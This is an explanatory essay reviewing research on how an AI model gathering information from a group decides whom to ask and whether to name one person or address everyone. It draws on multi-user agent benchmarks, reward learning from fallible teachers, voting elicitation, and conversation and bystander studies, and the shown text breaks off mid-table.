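A language model can read a vague profile, write a question and act on a reply such as "ask Dante" without special programming. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduces PeopleJoin, a benchmark that tests how well models do this. Each task takes place in a simulated organisation of 2 to 20 people. One of them asks the agent a question, and the agent can search that person's documents, look through a directory of colleagues and message any of them. Another language model plays the colleagues.

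The 500 question-answering tasks use databases from an existing benchmark, with the tables divided among the people. To answer a question, the agent might need to get department names from one colleague and budgets from another. In 25% of the tasks, the agent needs a table whose rows are split between two people. Another 9% have no answer because the necessary table was removed.

In 22% of the tasks, the agent needs a referral. For example, the directory might list Chen as having a document that Dante actually holds, and Chen can point the agent to Dante. The other profiles are often vague by design. For instance, "Chen might know about student demographics" doesn't specify which demographics.

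A language model scored each answer 0, 50 or 100. The best agent used GPT-4-turbo and averaged 54.8, compared with 48.7 for the same design with GPT-4o and 24.4 with the much smaller Phi-3-medium. Jhamtani and colleagues also compared it with simpler strategies:

| Strategy (GPT-4-turbo) | Average score | Messages per task | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to contact | 54.8 | 9.0 | 0.61 |
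| Message everyone once | 34.6 | 11.4 | 0.37 |
| Contact no colleagues | 19.2 | 4.1 | – |
| Ideal agent | 100 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

*Precision* is the share of contacted people whom the agent needed, averaged over tasks. *Recall* is the share of needed people whom the agent contacted. The best agent's recall was 0.89.

The agent that messaged everyone scored 20 points lower, even though it should have reached all the right people. It sent each colleague the user's original question and asked only once, so a colleague who held half the answer had to guess which half was needed.

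The best agent scored 87.5 on questions without an answer, 50.0 on those with a split table and 38.0 on those that needed a referral. The first score may overstate its ability, since an agent that gives up easily will do well on unanswerable questions. Jhamtani and colleagues looked at 40 imperfect results and found that in half of them, the agent hadn't contacted everyone it needed to. In another quarter, it had worded its question so badly or narrowly that the colleagues it asked concluded they had nothing relevant. An assistant that updates its directory after every reply could wrongly record someone as ignorant because its own question was bad.

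A precision of 0.61 means that about two in five messages went to people who couldn't help but still had to read the question, check what they had and reply. At this rate, an assistant that handled 20 requests a day and contacted one person about each would bother about eight people a day unnecessarily. People with broad, vague profiles would probably get more than their share of these messages.

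Low precision isn't necessarily a mistake, though. If a true answer is worth 2.8, as Dev's was, and the penalty for asking is 0.5, the assistant should be willing to ask someone with only a 20% chance of knowing, even though four out of five such questions would fail. Whether 0.61 is too low depends on how much trouble each message causes, but PeopleJoin only counts messages, words and people.

Its study with human participants doesn't fill this gap. In 100 of the tasks, a person played one of the colleagues, and the agent averaged 50, against 44 when a model played everyone. This is reassuring about the simulation, but Jhamtani and colleagues always gave the person the role of someone the agent needed, so the study didn't show how people react when an agent contacts them by mistake.

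The agent was much better at choosing people in a second set of 200 tasks, which asked it to summarise news articles held by different colleagues. GPT-4-turbo's precision was 0.99. Here, each person's profile listed keywords from their articles, such as "governor election". These clearer profiles may explain much of the improvement, but each organisation also covered only three topics, which makes the right people easier to spot.

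### Tests of newer models

The models in PeopleJoin date from 2023 and 2024. Current frontier models are good at drawing a fact out of a teammate, at least in small teams. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which one teammate holds the decisive fact but doesn't realise that it matters. Five frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, passed 88% of these tests on average, compared with 30% for seven open-weight models. Each model was scored only on tasks it had already solved when given all the facts. When models failed, they usually showed no sign of having noticed the problem.

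These teams have only two to five members, and a model passes if its team reaches the right answer. The model can get there by questioning everybody, so the 88% doesn't show that it knew whom to ask. Two other tests from November 2026 don't require the model to choose whom to ask. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a single operator holds all the missing facts. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) pairs agents and uses the older GPT-4o.

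*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores whether an agent takes its question to the right expert through a suitable channel, but it gives every agent a map of which role knows about what. Agents can still ask the wrong person. In one example, a manager asks finance about layoff policy, which belongs to human resources. The best model, GPT-5, scored 62% overall, but this figure also covers privacy, speed and what the agents shared, so it isn't the rate at which GPT-5 asked the right person.

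In the test closest to the assistant's problem, the agent isn't told who has which information or tools. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) ran 18 customer-service tasks in several ways. In one version, the agent works through a single participant who has all the company's information and tools. In another, six participants each have some of the information and tools. None of the six announces what they can do or refers the agent to anyone else.

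All four GPT models did worse with six participants than with one, although for two of them the difference could be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with six, succeeding 65% of the time. That was 11 points lower than with one participant, but its drop is one of the two that could be chance. With one participant, no two models clearly differed, but with six, five of the six pairs did. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that models can seem equally capable when there is only one person to ask and still differ a lot when they have to find out who has the answer.

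Many of the failures happened because the agent never obtained a necessary fact. Each model had between 10 and 37 such failures in 54 attempts. Hsu and Lu can't tell whether the agent asked badly or the simulated participant answered badly. They also divided knowledge and authority at the same time, so the results don't show which was harder to find.

Wrong guesses didn't count against the agent in this test. It could send up to 300 messages per task, and success depended on the final state of the company's database. Trying each participant in turn is reasonable with six simulated participants, but in a company of twenty people it could mean interrupting nineteen of them to find out about one invoice.

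## Choosing respondents over several rounds

An assistant that evaluates questions one at a time can miss two questions that are useful only together. Suppose the bistro suits the team only if Dev can climb the stairs and the bistro invoices the company. As before, booking the bistro is worth 10 if it suits the team and −10 if it doesn't, and booking the canteen is worth 6. The assistant gives each condition an independent 70% chance of being true, and it knows that Dev can answer the question about the stairs and Ben can answer the one about invoicing.

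If Dev says he can climb the stairs, the invoice could still spoil the booking. The bistro is then worth 4, as it was when only the stairs were in doubt, so the assistant books the canteen whether he says yes or no. Because Dev's answer alone can't change the booking, its value in the one-step calculation is zero, and so is the value of Ben's. But there is a 49% chance that both say yes, which would make the bistro worth 10. Asking both therefore raises the expected value from 6 to 0.49 × 10 + 0.51 × 6 = 7.96, but an assistant that looks only one question ahead will never ask either of them.

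Planning ahead also helps the assistant choose whom to ask first, because it needs the second answer only if the first is yes. If asking Dev carries a penalty of 1, because the question embarrasses him, and asking Ben carries a penalty of 0.2, the average total is 1.14 when the assistant starts with Dev and 0.9 when it starts with Ben. The total is lower with Ben first because Dev is spared the question 30% of the time.

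A one-step assistant assigns no value to referrals for the same reason. If Ana replies that Ben arranged the last dinner, the booking stays the same, but the assistant now knows whom to ask. A one-step assistant also undervalues answers it can reuse. If the team chooses between the same two places every month and stairs are the only issue, Dev's truthful answer is worth 2.8 each time. Even if asking carries a penalty of 5, which is too high for one dinner, the question is worth asking for a year of them.

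Planning several rounds of questions is hard because there are so many possible plans. With four people and five possible questions for each, there are 6,840 ways to ask three different questions in order, even before counting the possible answers.

### Learning from fallible teachers

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that must learn what people value while already acting for them. The paper calls the system's respondents "teachers" and the problem a *hidden utility bandit*. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms", like a gambler at a row of slot machines, and sees the reward from each choice. In the hidden version, it sees what an arm produces but not how much that is worth.

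At each step, the agent either acts or asks. If it pulls an arm, it gets an item, drawn with probabilities that it doesn't know, and earns the item's utility without seeing it. If it queries a teacher, it pays that teacher's price and learns which of two items the teacher prefers. A teacher who compares items i and j picks i with probability

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(i) − U(j))))

Here U is utility and β is the teacher's *rationality*. This is the *Boltzmann model* of a fallible person, who makes more mistakes when the two items are close in value. With β = 1, a teacher picks the better item 73% of the time if its utility is higher by 1 and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. With β = 0, the teacher picks at random, and with a very high β, the teacher is almost never wrong.

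Freedman and colleagues' method, *active teacher selection*, keeps probabilities for the utilities and for what each arm produces. Before each step, it simulates many sequences of actions, questions and answers, then takes the step with the highest estimated long-run reward, giving later rewards less weight.

In the first test, a program recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. In one version, application papers have a relevance of 8 for the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, but the program doesn't know these values. Each day, it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper. If it recommends a conference, the student reads one paper from it, and the program earns points equal to that paper's relevance. The professors charge nothing, but the student reads no paper on days when the program asks one of them. Their β values are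 0, 0.01 and 50, so the first professor guesses, the second does barely better, and the third is almost always right.

Over 1,000 steps in each of 20 versions of this task, active teacher selection earned more on average than programs that gathered answers for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped. It asked fewer questions at the start but kept asking occasionally. However, those programs were weak competition because they relied on the second professor, who prefers application papers to benchmark papers only 51% of the time.

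When the method could decide only when to ask, and a randomly chosen professor answered, it did much worse and typically failed to find the best conference. This supports choosing respondents individually, but two of the three professors were nearly useless, and the members of a real team probably differ less.

In the second test, the arms are two vaccines and no vaccine, and the teachers are three kinds of COVID-19 test. A symptom survey is cheap and unreliable, a PCR test is the most accurate and most expensive, and an antigen test is in between. Active teacher selection found the best vaccine while using few expensive tests. A program that picked arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more, but it never learned which vaccine was best.

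This program probably did well mainly because it avoided losing turns to testing. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it did well because it avoided the charge for each test, but by their figures a random arm earns about 6.1 per step, while even a PCR test subtracts only 0.31. Under either explanation, learning is worthwhile only if enough decisions remain to use what was learned.

### When a less rational teacher is more useful

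Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, take the one-step shortcut. Their learner doesn't act at all and only tries to learn the utility function. For each teacher, it calculates how far its beliefs would be from the truth, on average, after that teacher's next answer. It then asks the teacher with the lowest expected error:

β* = argmin over β of E[error(belief after the answer)]

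The average E covers both the utility functions that might be true and the answers the teacher might give.

This method sometimes picks a less rational teacher over a more rational one. Suppose the learner already knows that application papers are more relevant than benchmark papers, but not by how much. A perfectly rational teacher picks application papers every time, so the learner finds out nothing new. A teacher with β = 1 picks them 95% of the time if the gap is 3 but only 73% of the time if it is 1, so the learner can estimate the gap from the rate of mistakes. The size of the gap matters in the conference example, where a different conference becomes the best one if application papers score 6 instead of 8.

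If the learner doesn't yet know which type of paper is better, the most rational teacher is the best one to ask. In a simulation by Barnett and colleagues, 21 teachers with rationality (β) values from 0 to 4 compared restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly. The one-step rule selected highly rational teachers at first, then less rational ones as the learner became more certain. Over 100 questions, the learner estimated the utility function more accurately with this rule than by always asking the most rational teacher, choosing at random, or always asking a teacher with β = 1.

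A teacher can also be too unreliable to be useful for learning the size of a gap. Freedman and colleagues suggest that asking their second professor, with β = 0.01, can sometimes be worthwhile for this purpose, but that professor picks application papers 50.75% of the time if the gap is 3 and 50.25% if it is 1. The program would need more than 100,000 answers to tell these apart with a 5% chance of error, compared with about 27 from a professor with β = 1.

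Even 27 is too many for a group chat. In the model, each answer is an independent draw, but Chloe would repeat her first answer or mute the assistant. Asking her how strongly she prefers the bistro would be simpler.

The learner also has to know β. A teacher with β = 1 and a gap of 3 behaves exactly like one with β = 3 and a gap of 1, so the learner can't tell from choices alone whether a teacher is unreliable or the decision is close. Freedman and colleagues show that a system can estimate teachers' β values relative to one another if all the teachers compare the same pair of items.

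They describe their planner as an extension of this one-step rule but didn't test the two against each other, so it is unclear how much of the planner's success comes from looking ahead.

### When respondents want different things

Both methods assume that all the teachers share one utility function and differ only in how accurately they report it. This is reasonable for a question with one right answer, such as whether the bistro sends invoices, but not for questions of taste. Barnett and colleagues leave those to future work, giving disagreement about restaurants as their example.

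Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each prefer the bistro by 2, Dev prefers the canteen by 2, and all four report this reliably. Three of the four answers are then for the bistro. If a system gives everyone β = 1 and fits a single shared preference to these answers, the best fit is about 1.1 in favour of the bistro, which is nobody's actual preference.

Estimating β separately for each person makes things worse for Dev. Because he keeps disagreeing with the other three, the value that fits him best is 0, the lowest the model allows. The system then treats his answers as random, so it gains nothing by asking him again. Asking him more questions wouldn't correct the estimate, because the model would count each new disagreement as another mistake.

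A separate utility function for each person would avoid this, but the assistant would still have to combine them. Freedman and colleagues leave that to social choice theory, which studies how groups can make decisions based on individual preferences.

### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, model each person separately. Their method, *adaptive group elicitation*, is designed to predict how everyone in a group would answer certain target questions without asking those questions. In each round, it chooses one other question and a limited number of people to answer it.

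A language model chooses the question. It first measures how uncertain it is about each person v, given D, the answers so far:

H(v | D) = Σ H(v's answer to x′ | D)

The sum covers the target questions x′. H is *entropy*, which is high when the model gives several answers similar probabilities. For each question x that the system could ask, the model then simulates everyone's answers and calculates how much its uncertainty would fall:

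EIG(x) = Σ (H(v | D) − E[H(v | D and v's answer to x)])

This sum covers all the people in the group. The system asks the question with the highest total, its *expected information gain*.

A graph neural network, a program that learns from connections, helps choose the respondents. It links each person to their answers and to characteristics such as age group. From these links, it computes an *embedding* for each person, a list of numbers that is similar for people who tend to answer alike. The system groups people into k clusters by embedding and asks the person at the centre of each cluster.

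The network then fills in everyone else's answers. It estimates the probability that person v would choose answer c to question x as

p(c | v, x) = exp(z_v · z_c / τ) / Σ exp(z_v · z_c′ / τ)

Here z_v and z_c are the embeddings of the person and the answer, and their product is higher when the two match well. The sum is over all possible answers c′, and τ controls how strongly the network favours the best match. The real and predicted answers are added to D, and the next round begins.

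Ding and colleagues tested this on three datasets: the Cooperative Election Study (CES), a large survey of American voters; OpinionQA, which has questions about social and political topics; and Twin-2K, which covers economic preferences and personality. They trained the system on people from the American South and tested it on people from the West. It could ask 10%, 30% or 50% of the group in each round.

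The system predicted the target answers more accurately than three rival methods on all three datasets and at all three budgets. On CES, when it could ask 10% of people, its accuracy was 17.1% higher in relative terms than the best rival's after one question and 12.6% higher after four. But none of the rivals had the graph network, so this result doesn't show how much it helped to choose the right people. Ding and colleagues also compared cluster centres with random respondents, which gives a better idea. These are the CES results after four rounds:

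| People asked per round | How the system chose them | Accuracy for everyone | Accuracy for the hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0% | 42.0% |
| 30% | At random | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| 30% | Cluster centres | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| 50% | At random | 79.3% | 72.0% |
| 50% | Cluster centres | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| Everyone | – | 80.6% | 90.9% |

Choosing respondents carefully added less than one percentage point for the group as a whole, so most of the system's lead over its rivals probably came from the network's predictions. It added 7 to 11 points for the "hardest" 5%, the people whose own answers most improve the predictions about them.

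If Dev can't climb stairs, he is likely to be one of these people. Most office workers his age can manage a flight, so a prediction based on his characteristics would be wrong. In a survey of thousands, one wrong guess hardly changes the average, but here it would keep Dev from attending the dinner.

Ding and colleagues also prove that choosing the most informative question and respondents together in each round, without planning further ahead, gets at least 43% of the information that the best possible plan would. The system they tested uses cluster centres instead of the most informative people, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it. The proof also requires diminishing returns, meaning that an answer must never become more valuable because the system already has another one. Dev's and Ben's answers break this condition, since each is worth nothing alone and the two together are worth 1.96.

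In practice, looking ahead helped very little. They simulated three possible futures for each of the ten most promising questions. At the 10% budget, this gave an accuracy of 48.5%, compared with 48.8% for the one-step method. Each survey answer adds a little information, so it makes sense that one-step choices do well there. But bookings often depend on a few conditions that must all hold. An assistant can catch the simplest such cases by also estimating the value of asking two questions together, and 20 possible questions form only 190 pairs.

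A team chat differs from a survey in other ways too. Survey respondents don't hear each other, so the system can safely assume that asking one person doesn't change anyone else's answers. In a shared chat, asking Ana might change Chloe's answer from the one the system had predicted. The system also learned from many earlier respondents and used details such as their religion, income and political party. A workplace assistant would have far fewer people to learn from and shouldn't need those details.

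### Asking voters only what could change the winner

If the team agrees to vote, the voting rule combines their preferences, so the assistant only has to learn enough about those preferences to identify the winner. In *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, Lu and Boutilier choose questions by looking at the worst case. The *maximum regret* of an option is the most its score could fall short of the winner's, given the answers so far. The assistant provisionally picks the option with the lowest maximum regret (the *minimax regret* choice), then asks the question that could reduce that regret the most.

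Suppose Dev is away and the other three are choosing between the bistro, the canteen and a noodle bar. Each person's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the third gets 0, a rule known as the *Borda count*. The assistant has part of the picture:

| Voter | What the assistant knows | Rankings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Canteen first, bistro second, noodle bar third | 1 |
| Ben | Noodle bar third | 2 |
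| Chloe | Prefers the bistro to the canteen | 3 |

If the assistant picks the bistro, the canteen could beat it by 1 point, which happens if Ben prefers the canteen and Chloe doesn't put the noodle bar between the other two. If the assistant picks the canteen, the bistro could beat it by 2. The noodle bar could lose by as much as 5 if chosen. The bistro is therefore the provisional choice, with a maximum regret of 1.

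Asking Ben whether he prefers the bistro or the canteen settles the matter. If he says the bistro, it wins, and if he says the canteen, the canteen wins or ties. Chloe's complete ranking would settle it only if she put the noodle bar second. The assistant should therefore ask Ben, even though it is less certain about Chloe's preferences.

The assistant found the right question by asking about its provisional choice and the strongest rival. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* calls its version of this method for votes the "current solution strategy", and *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes such a strategy for a single user. Lu and Boutilier report that choosing questions by regret works well on several real datasets, although in the worst case most voting rules need nearly everyone's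 complete preferences. If the assistant stops before it asks Ben, it books the bistro whatever he thinks. *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) studies how someone could steer an election by choosing which questions to ask.

Comparing specific pairs takes some calculation, and people may find it easier to name their favourites in order. In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) allow only *next-best queries*, which ask a person for their next favourite. The assistant can ask for someone's third choice only after it has heard the first two. Shah and Yu judge a method by its *competitive ratio*, the worst-case ratio of the number of questions it asks to the fewest that could have proved the winner with hindsight.

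The ratio depends heavily on the voting rule:

| Rule | Best possible competitive ratio with m options |
|---|---|
| Most first choices wins | 2 |
| Most places in people's top k wins, for k of 2 or more | k |
| Borda count | At least 3 and at most 20√m, for m of 5 or more |
| Any rule that elects an option whenever it beats each other option head to head | Grows in proportion to m |

The upper limit of 20√m for the Borda count is of little use for a dinner. Asking everyone for a complete ranking already has a ratio of at most m, and 20√m is smaller than m only when there are more than 400 options.

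Another of Shah and Yu's methods, *level pruning*, is more useful to a team. It collects everyone's first choice, then their second, and so on. After each round, it computes which options could still win and stops questioning anyone who has already ranked all of them.

Suppose 21 people rank ten restaurants by Borda count. Ten people put the bistro first and the canteen second, and another ten put the canteen first and the bistro second. The last person puts the bistro ninth and the canteen tenth. After two rounds, only those two restaurants can win, and 20 people have already placed both. The assistant then questions only the last person and finishes after 49 questions, compared with 189 if it kept asking everyone. However, the person with the most unusual taste has to answer nine questions, while the others answer two each.

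Shah and Yu also tried level pruning on real rankings, with at least 7,000 elections for each voting rule. It typically took about twice the minimum number of questions, and this ratio didn't clearly rise with the number of options. Pruning helped most with the Borda count and made no difference for rules that count how many people rank an option in their top k.

All these methods treat a question as equally burdensome whoever answers it, and a ranking doesn't show how much the outcome matters to each person. If Dev comes along and can't climb stairs, ranking the bistro last lowers its score no more than if he just disliked the soup. Before the vote, the assistant should therefore rule out any place that someone in the group can't get into.

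## Naming one person or asking the whole group

The assistant still doesn't know whether the bistro will invoice the company, but it thinks Ben is most likely to know. It can write "Ben, does the bistro send invoices?" or "Does anyone know if the bistro sends invoices?" Everyone in the chat sees the message either way, but if the assistant names Ben, he knows he should reply and the other three know they can leave it to him.

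### What a name obliges people to do

*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) sets out rules for how people take turns to talk. The rules apply at each point where a speaker could have finished. If the speaker has selected someone, that person "has the right and is obliged to take next turn to speak", and nobody else has that right. Otherwise, whoever starts first gets the turn, and if nobody starts, the speaker can carry on. A question to a named person therefore obliges that person to respond, while anyone may answer a question to the whole group but nobody has to.

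Speakers can also select someone with a look, or by asking something that only one person could answer. An assistant in a text chat can't look at anyone, but it can ask that kind of question. "Could whoever booked the last dinner tell me if the bistro sends invoices?" selects Ben even if the assistant doesn't know he booked it.

People nearly always respond when a speaker selects them to answer a question. Stivers and Robinson (2006), in *A preference for progressivity in interaction*, collected about 260 questions from video recordings of friends, families, and doctors with their patients, all speaking American English in groups of three or more. The selected person responded 97% of the time and gave an actual answer about 85% of the time. Most of the other responses were "I don't know" or a question in return.

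This pressure to answer can also produce guesses. In one exchange, someone who had driven past a building but not inspected it reported that it didn't appear to be in bad condition. Ben might write "I think so" about the invoice because "no idea" seems an inadequate answer to a direct question. The assistant could reduce this risk by asking whether he knows, and by treating "I think so" as weaker evidence than "yes, they sent one last time".

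Naming one person can also keep a better-informed person quiet. Stivers and Robinson describe three housemates cooking French fries. Judy asked Gio whether the fries were done. Robert, the best cook in the house, was slightly closer to the stove, and he and Gio both went to look. Robert said nothing, Gio said they were done, and Robert turned away. If the assistant asks Ana about the invoice and she guesses confidently, Ben may likewise say nothing, even if he knows more.

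### When someone else answers

Other people sometimes answer for the person the speaker selected. Stivers and Robinson found that this happens when the selected person doesn't respond at once, says they can't answer, or is clearly struggling. At one family dinner, a mother asked the father what he was doing by the phone. He said nothing for 0.7 seconds, and then their son explained that his father was listening. In another recording, a woman left the room just as a housemate asked her a question, and even then a third housemate waited 0.8 seconds before answering for her.

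People who responded in place of the selected person almost always gave an answer, whereas the selected person might say "I don't know" or ask for the question again. Stivers and Robinson conclude that people give the selected person the first chance to answer, but would rather get an answer from someone else than wait for that person's.

How often others step in depends on who is asked. Stivers studied children's visits to the doctor in 2001 and found that doctors often asked the child questions, but parents gave most of the answers. Even parents of two- and three-year-olds usually waited before answering. In one visit, a doctor asked a six-year-old girl what was wrong. After 1.1 seconds she said she didn't know, and her mother described the symptoms only after that.

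These substitutes can make a public question more valuable to an assistant. Suppose again that Dev misses half his messages, so asking him in private is worth 1.4. If the assistant asks him in the shared chat, and Ben offers his 80%-reliable guess whenever Dev doesn't reply, the question is worth 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 1.28 = 2.04. The extra 0.64 might not justify asking publicly if the question would expose Dev to his colleagues, but a question about invoices wouldn't expose anyone.

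The assistant has to notice who answered. If Ben is right only 60% of the time and the assistant treats his "he can" as if Dev had written it, Ben's answer makes the booking 0.24 worse on average than no answer. Ben may have much less evidence than the son at the dinner, who could see his father listening, or the mother, who had watched her daughter fall ill.

All these recordings are of spoken conversation, where people notice even a second of silence. In a chat, Dev may be in a meeting, so Ben can't tell when it is reasonable to answer for him. Ben might wait all day, or he might reply within seconds, before Dev has seen the message. If Dev then sees that Ben has already answered, he may not bother to add his own answer.

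### Diffusion of responsibility

A group question may get no reply even if everyone could answer it. One reason is what psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. *A Summary of the Bystander Effect* (2016) describes a 1968 experiment in which John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this idea. Each participant sat alone in a room and believed they were talking with other students through a microphone. The other voices were recordings, and one of them began to sound like someone having a seizure. Most participants who believed they were the only listener went for help, but only 31% did when they believed four others were listening.

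Even so, the victim may be no worse off with more listeners. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping, independently of one another, there is an 84% chance that at least one will. Real emergencies offer some support for this. Philpot and colleagues (2019) examined security-camera footage of more than 200 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during more than 90% of them, and this was more likely when more people were present. A question to the whole group can therefore have a good chance of getting an answer even though each person is less likely to give one.

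A request for information in a chat is much closer to the assistant's situation. In a study from 2000, Patrick Markey asked for help in 400 groups on Yahoo! Chat, for example with how to look at someone's profile. Some requests went to the whole group and others named one member. Larger groups took longer to help when the request named no one, but not when it named someone. The average wait was about 36 seconds when the request named someone and 52 seconds when it didn't.

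A difference of fifteen seconds wouldn't matter for a dinner booking. Group size could matter more in a company channel with hundreds of members, where everyone can reasonably expect somebody else to reply. But Markey's question was how to view a profile, which many chat users know, so he could name almost anyone. If only Ben knows about the invoice, naming Chloe won't get an answer any sooner. Markey's groups were also full of strangers, and colleagues may feel more responsible for a question that affects their own team.

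Eye contact may have a similar effect to using someone's name. In a 1980 experiment by Valentine, an actor dropped coins near women at New York bus stops. The women helped more often and more quickly if the actor then looked at them, whether or not another bystander was there.

### An experiment with a facilitator bot

*How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2022) directly compared messages that named one person with messages to the whole group. The messages were meant to encourage quiet people to contribute, not to get missing information. The researchers recruited 185 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in 42 groups of three to six strangers, who used invented names. After a few minutes of small talk, each group had half an hour to write an advertising slogan for a bake sale.

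Every six minutes, a bot counted each member's messages and the different words they had used. It picked out the member who was lowest on either count, and then did one of six things, depending on the group:

- In the *public named* condition, it told that member, in front of everyone, that they had written relatively few messages and asked for their opinion.
- In the *private named* condition, it sent the same message so that only that member could see it.
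- In the *public group* condition, it told everyone that some people had written relatively few messages, and asked for their opinions.
- In the *private group* condition, it used the same wording as the public group message but with a tag marking it as private.
- In the *peer* condition, it privately asked the most active member to bring the quiet one into the conversation.
- In the *control* condition, it only made a general statement that balanced participation is important.

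Do and colleagues measured balance with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person contributes everything. They gave more weight to messages that were relevant, clear and informative. For example, in a group of four where three people contribute equally, the coefficient is 0.19 if the fourth contributes about a fifth as much as each of the others, 0.15 if a third as much, and 0.10 if about half as much.

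After the discussion, everyone rated how embarrassing and intrusive the bot's messages were, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Condition | Gini coefficient | Embarrassment | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public named | 0.19 | 3.91 | 3.75 |
| Private named | 0.11 | 3.38 | 2.89 |
| Public group | 0.10 | 3.58 | 4.06 |
| Private group | 0.13 | 3.23 | 3.76 |
| Peer | not reported | 2.93 | 2.86 |
| Control | 0.15 | 4.12 | 4.34 |

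The researchers had expected public messages to work better when they named someone, because everyone could see whether that person responded. Consistent with this, an earlier pilot by Tegos and colleagues had found that naming a student encouraged more interaction, although students preferred messages to the whole group. In the new experiment, however, participation was least balanced with public named messages, and significantly less balanced than with private named or public group messages.

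Participants' comments suggest a reason. Some said that a public message was hard to ignore, but 20 of the roughly 30 people in that condition said it could embarrass someone and make them withdraw. Ten said that people might feel singled out or even attacked. Do and colleagues suggest that some quiet members replied once under pressure and then withdrew. This would be less of a problem for an assistant that needs only one answer, but it might matter the next time the assistant has a question.

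Each condition had only seven groups, so one or two very unbalanced discussions could have had a large effect. The coefficient varied much more among the public named groups than in any other condition. But Do and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the six minutes before each message with the six minutes after, so imbalance from the start in those groups probably doesn't fully explain the result.

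### Private named or public group messages

Do and colleagues favour private named messages overall, a preference supported by participants' ratings but not by the balance scores. Participants found the private named message less intrusive and slightly less embarrassing than the public group message, and rated its effectiveness at 5.19 out of 7, compared with 4.23. The balance scores were similar, at 0.11 for the private named message and 0.10 for the public group message, and both were significantly better than the control message's score.

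These ratings support sending messages privately more than they support naming someone. Across the four combinations of private or public and named or unnamed, private messages were about half a point less embarrassing than public ones, a significant difference. Naming someone made no significant difference to embarrassment or intrusiveness. But the people the bot had picked out reported about 0.7 points more embarrassment than the others.

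Oddly, people rated the control message, a general remark about participation that singled out nobody, as the most embarrassing and most intrusive. They may have disliked being lectured, or the survey may have measured annoyance with the bot as much as embarrassment. Either way, a half-point difference on this scale is weak evidence about how Dev would feel about seeing his name in a question about stairs.

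In written comments on the private named condition, 24 participants said the message avoided public embarrassment, but 12 said it was easy to ignore, and nine said a person could still feel singled out. Eight complained that nobody else could see what the bot was doing. In the public group condition, 22 liked that the message singled nobody out, but 17 said it was unclear whom the bot meant. One participant said it seemed to accuse the whole group of slacking when they weren't. The most common complaint about private group messages, made by 15 people, was that they were easy to ignore.

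Confusion about whom a message is for may be worse with a clarifying question than with a call for more participation. If Ben thinks a question about the budget is for Ana, and she thinks it is for him, the assistant gets no answer. A talkative member who wrongly thinks a call for more participation is meant for them just writes a few unnecessary messages.

### Asking a colleague to ask

In the peer condition, the bot suggested a message for another person to send to the quiet member. Many peers rewrote it to fit the conversation, for instance by asking "@Kathy, what's your favorite at this point?" The quiet member was still named in public, but people rated the bot as significantly less embarrassing and intrusive than when it named the member itself. They also rated the peer as more influential than the bot in the public named condition (5.95 against 4.95). So the discomfort depends partly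 on who asks and how they word it, not just on being named.

However, participation wasn't significantly more balanced than with public named messages, partly because some peers ignored the bot. They said they were busy with the discussion, that the quiet member had just spoken, or that nobody had responded to their last attempt. Others found the role awkward, and some people worried that the group would get annoyed with the peer.

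Peers showed some sign of learning from the task. Before and after the experiment, participants rated how likely they were to involve a quiet member if nobody else did. The average rose by 0.24 in the peer condition and fell by 0.47 in the public named condition, although the difference was only marginally significant. Do and colleagues suggest that people who saw the bot call on quiet members may have left the job to it, which would be another case of diffusion of responsibility.

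The dinner assistant could ask Ana to check with Ben about the invoice, especially if he tends to ignore bots. The assistant would then have to wait for two people instead of one, and Ana might change the question when she passes it on. It shouldn't ask her to find out about Dev and the stairs, since that would reveal its suspicion.

### How far the experiment applies to clarifying questions

All of the bot's messages were about participation, and the ones that named someone criticized that person for not contributing enough, even if they added that the person's opinions were important. "Ben, does the bistro send invoices?" implies only that Ben might know something useful, so the experiment probably overstates how much a routine question would embarrass him. It may understate the effect on Dev, who would have to discuss his health with people he sees every day, whereas the experiment's participants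 could leave after an hour and never meet again.

The bot also had a different goal from an assistant asking a clarifying question. It succeeded if a quiet person contributed more over half an hour, whatever they said. The assistant needs a particular fact, regardless of how much else the person who supplies it says. Groups with more balanced participation didn't write noticeably better slogans. The control groups' slogans had the highest average rating, although the differences could easily be due to chance.

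The bot chose among fixed messages by counting words, so it could mistake a thoughtful person for a disengaged one. A current language model could read the discussion and ask about something specific, as the peers did. Do and colleagues' results suggest that the form of a message matters, but they are weaker evidence of how much it matters for today's assistants. Researchers compared private and public facilitation again in 2026.

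### When to use each form

The better form depends largely on who has the information. Suppose each of the four team members would reply to 80% of named questions but only a third of group questions, because they tend to leave those to the others. These figures are invented. Suppose also that they decide independently whether to reply, and that people who don't know the answer say nothing. The assistant then has these chances of getting everything it needs:

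| Who has the information | Named question | Group question |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, and the assistant knows this | 80% | 33% |
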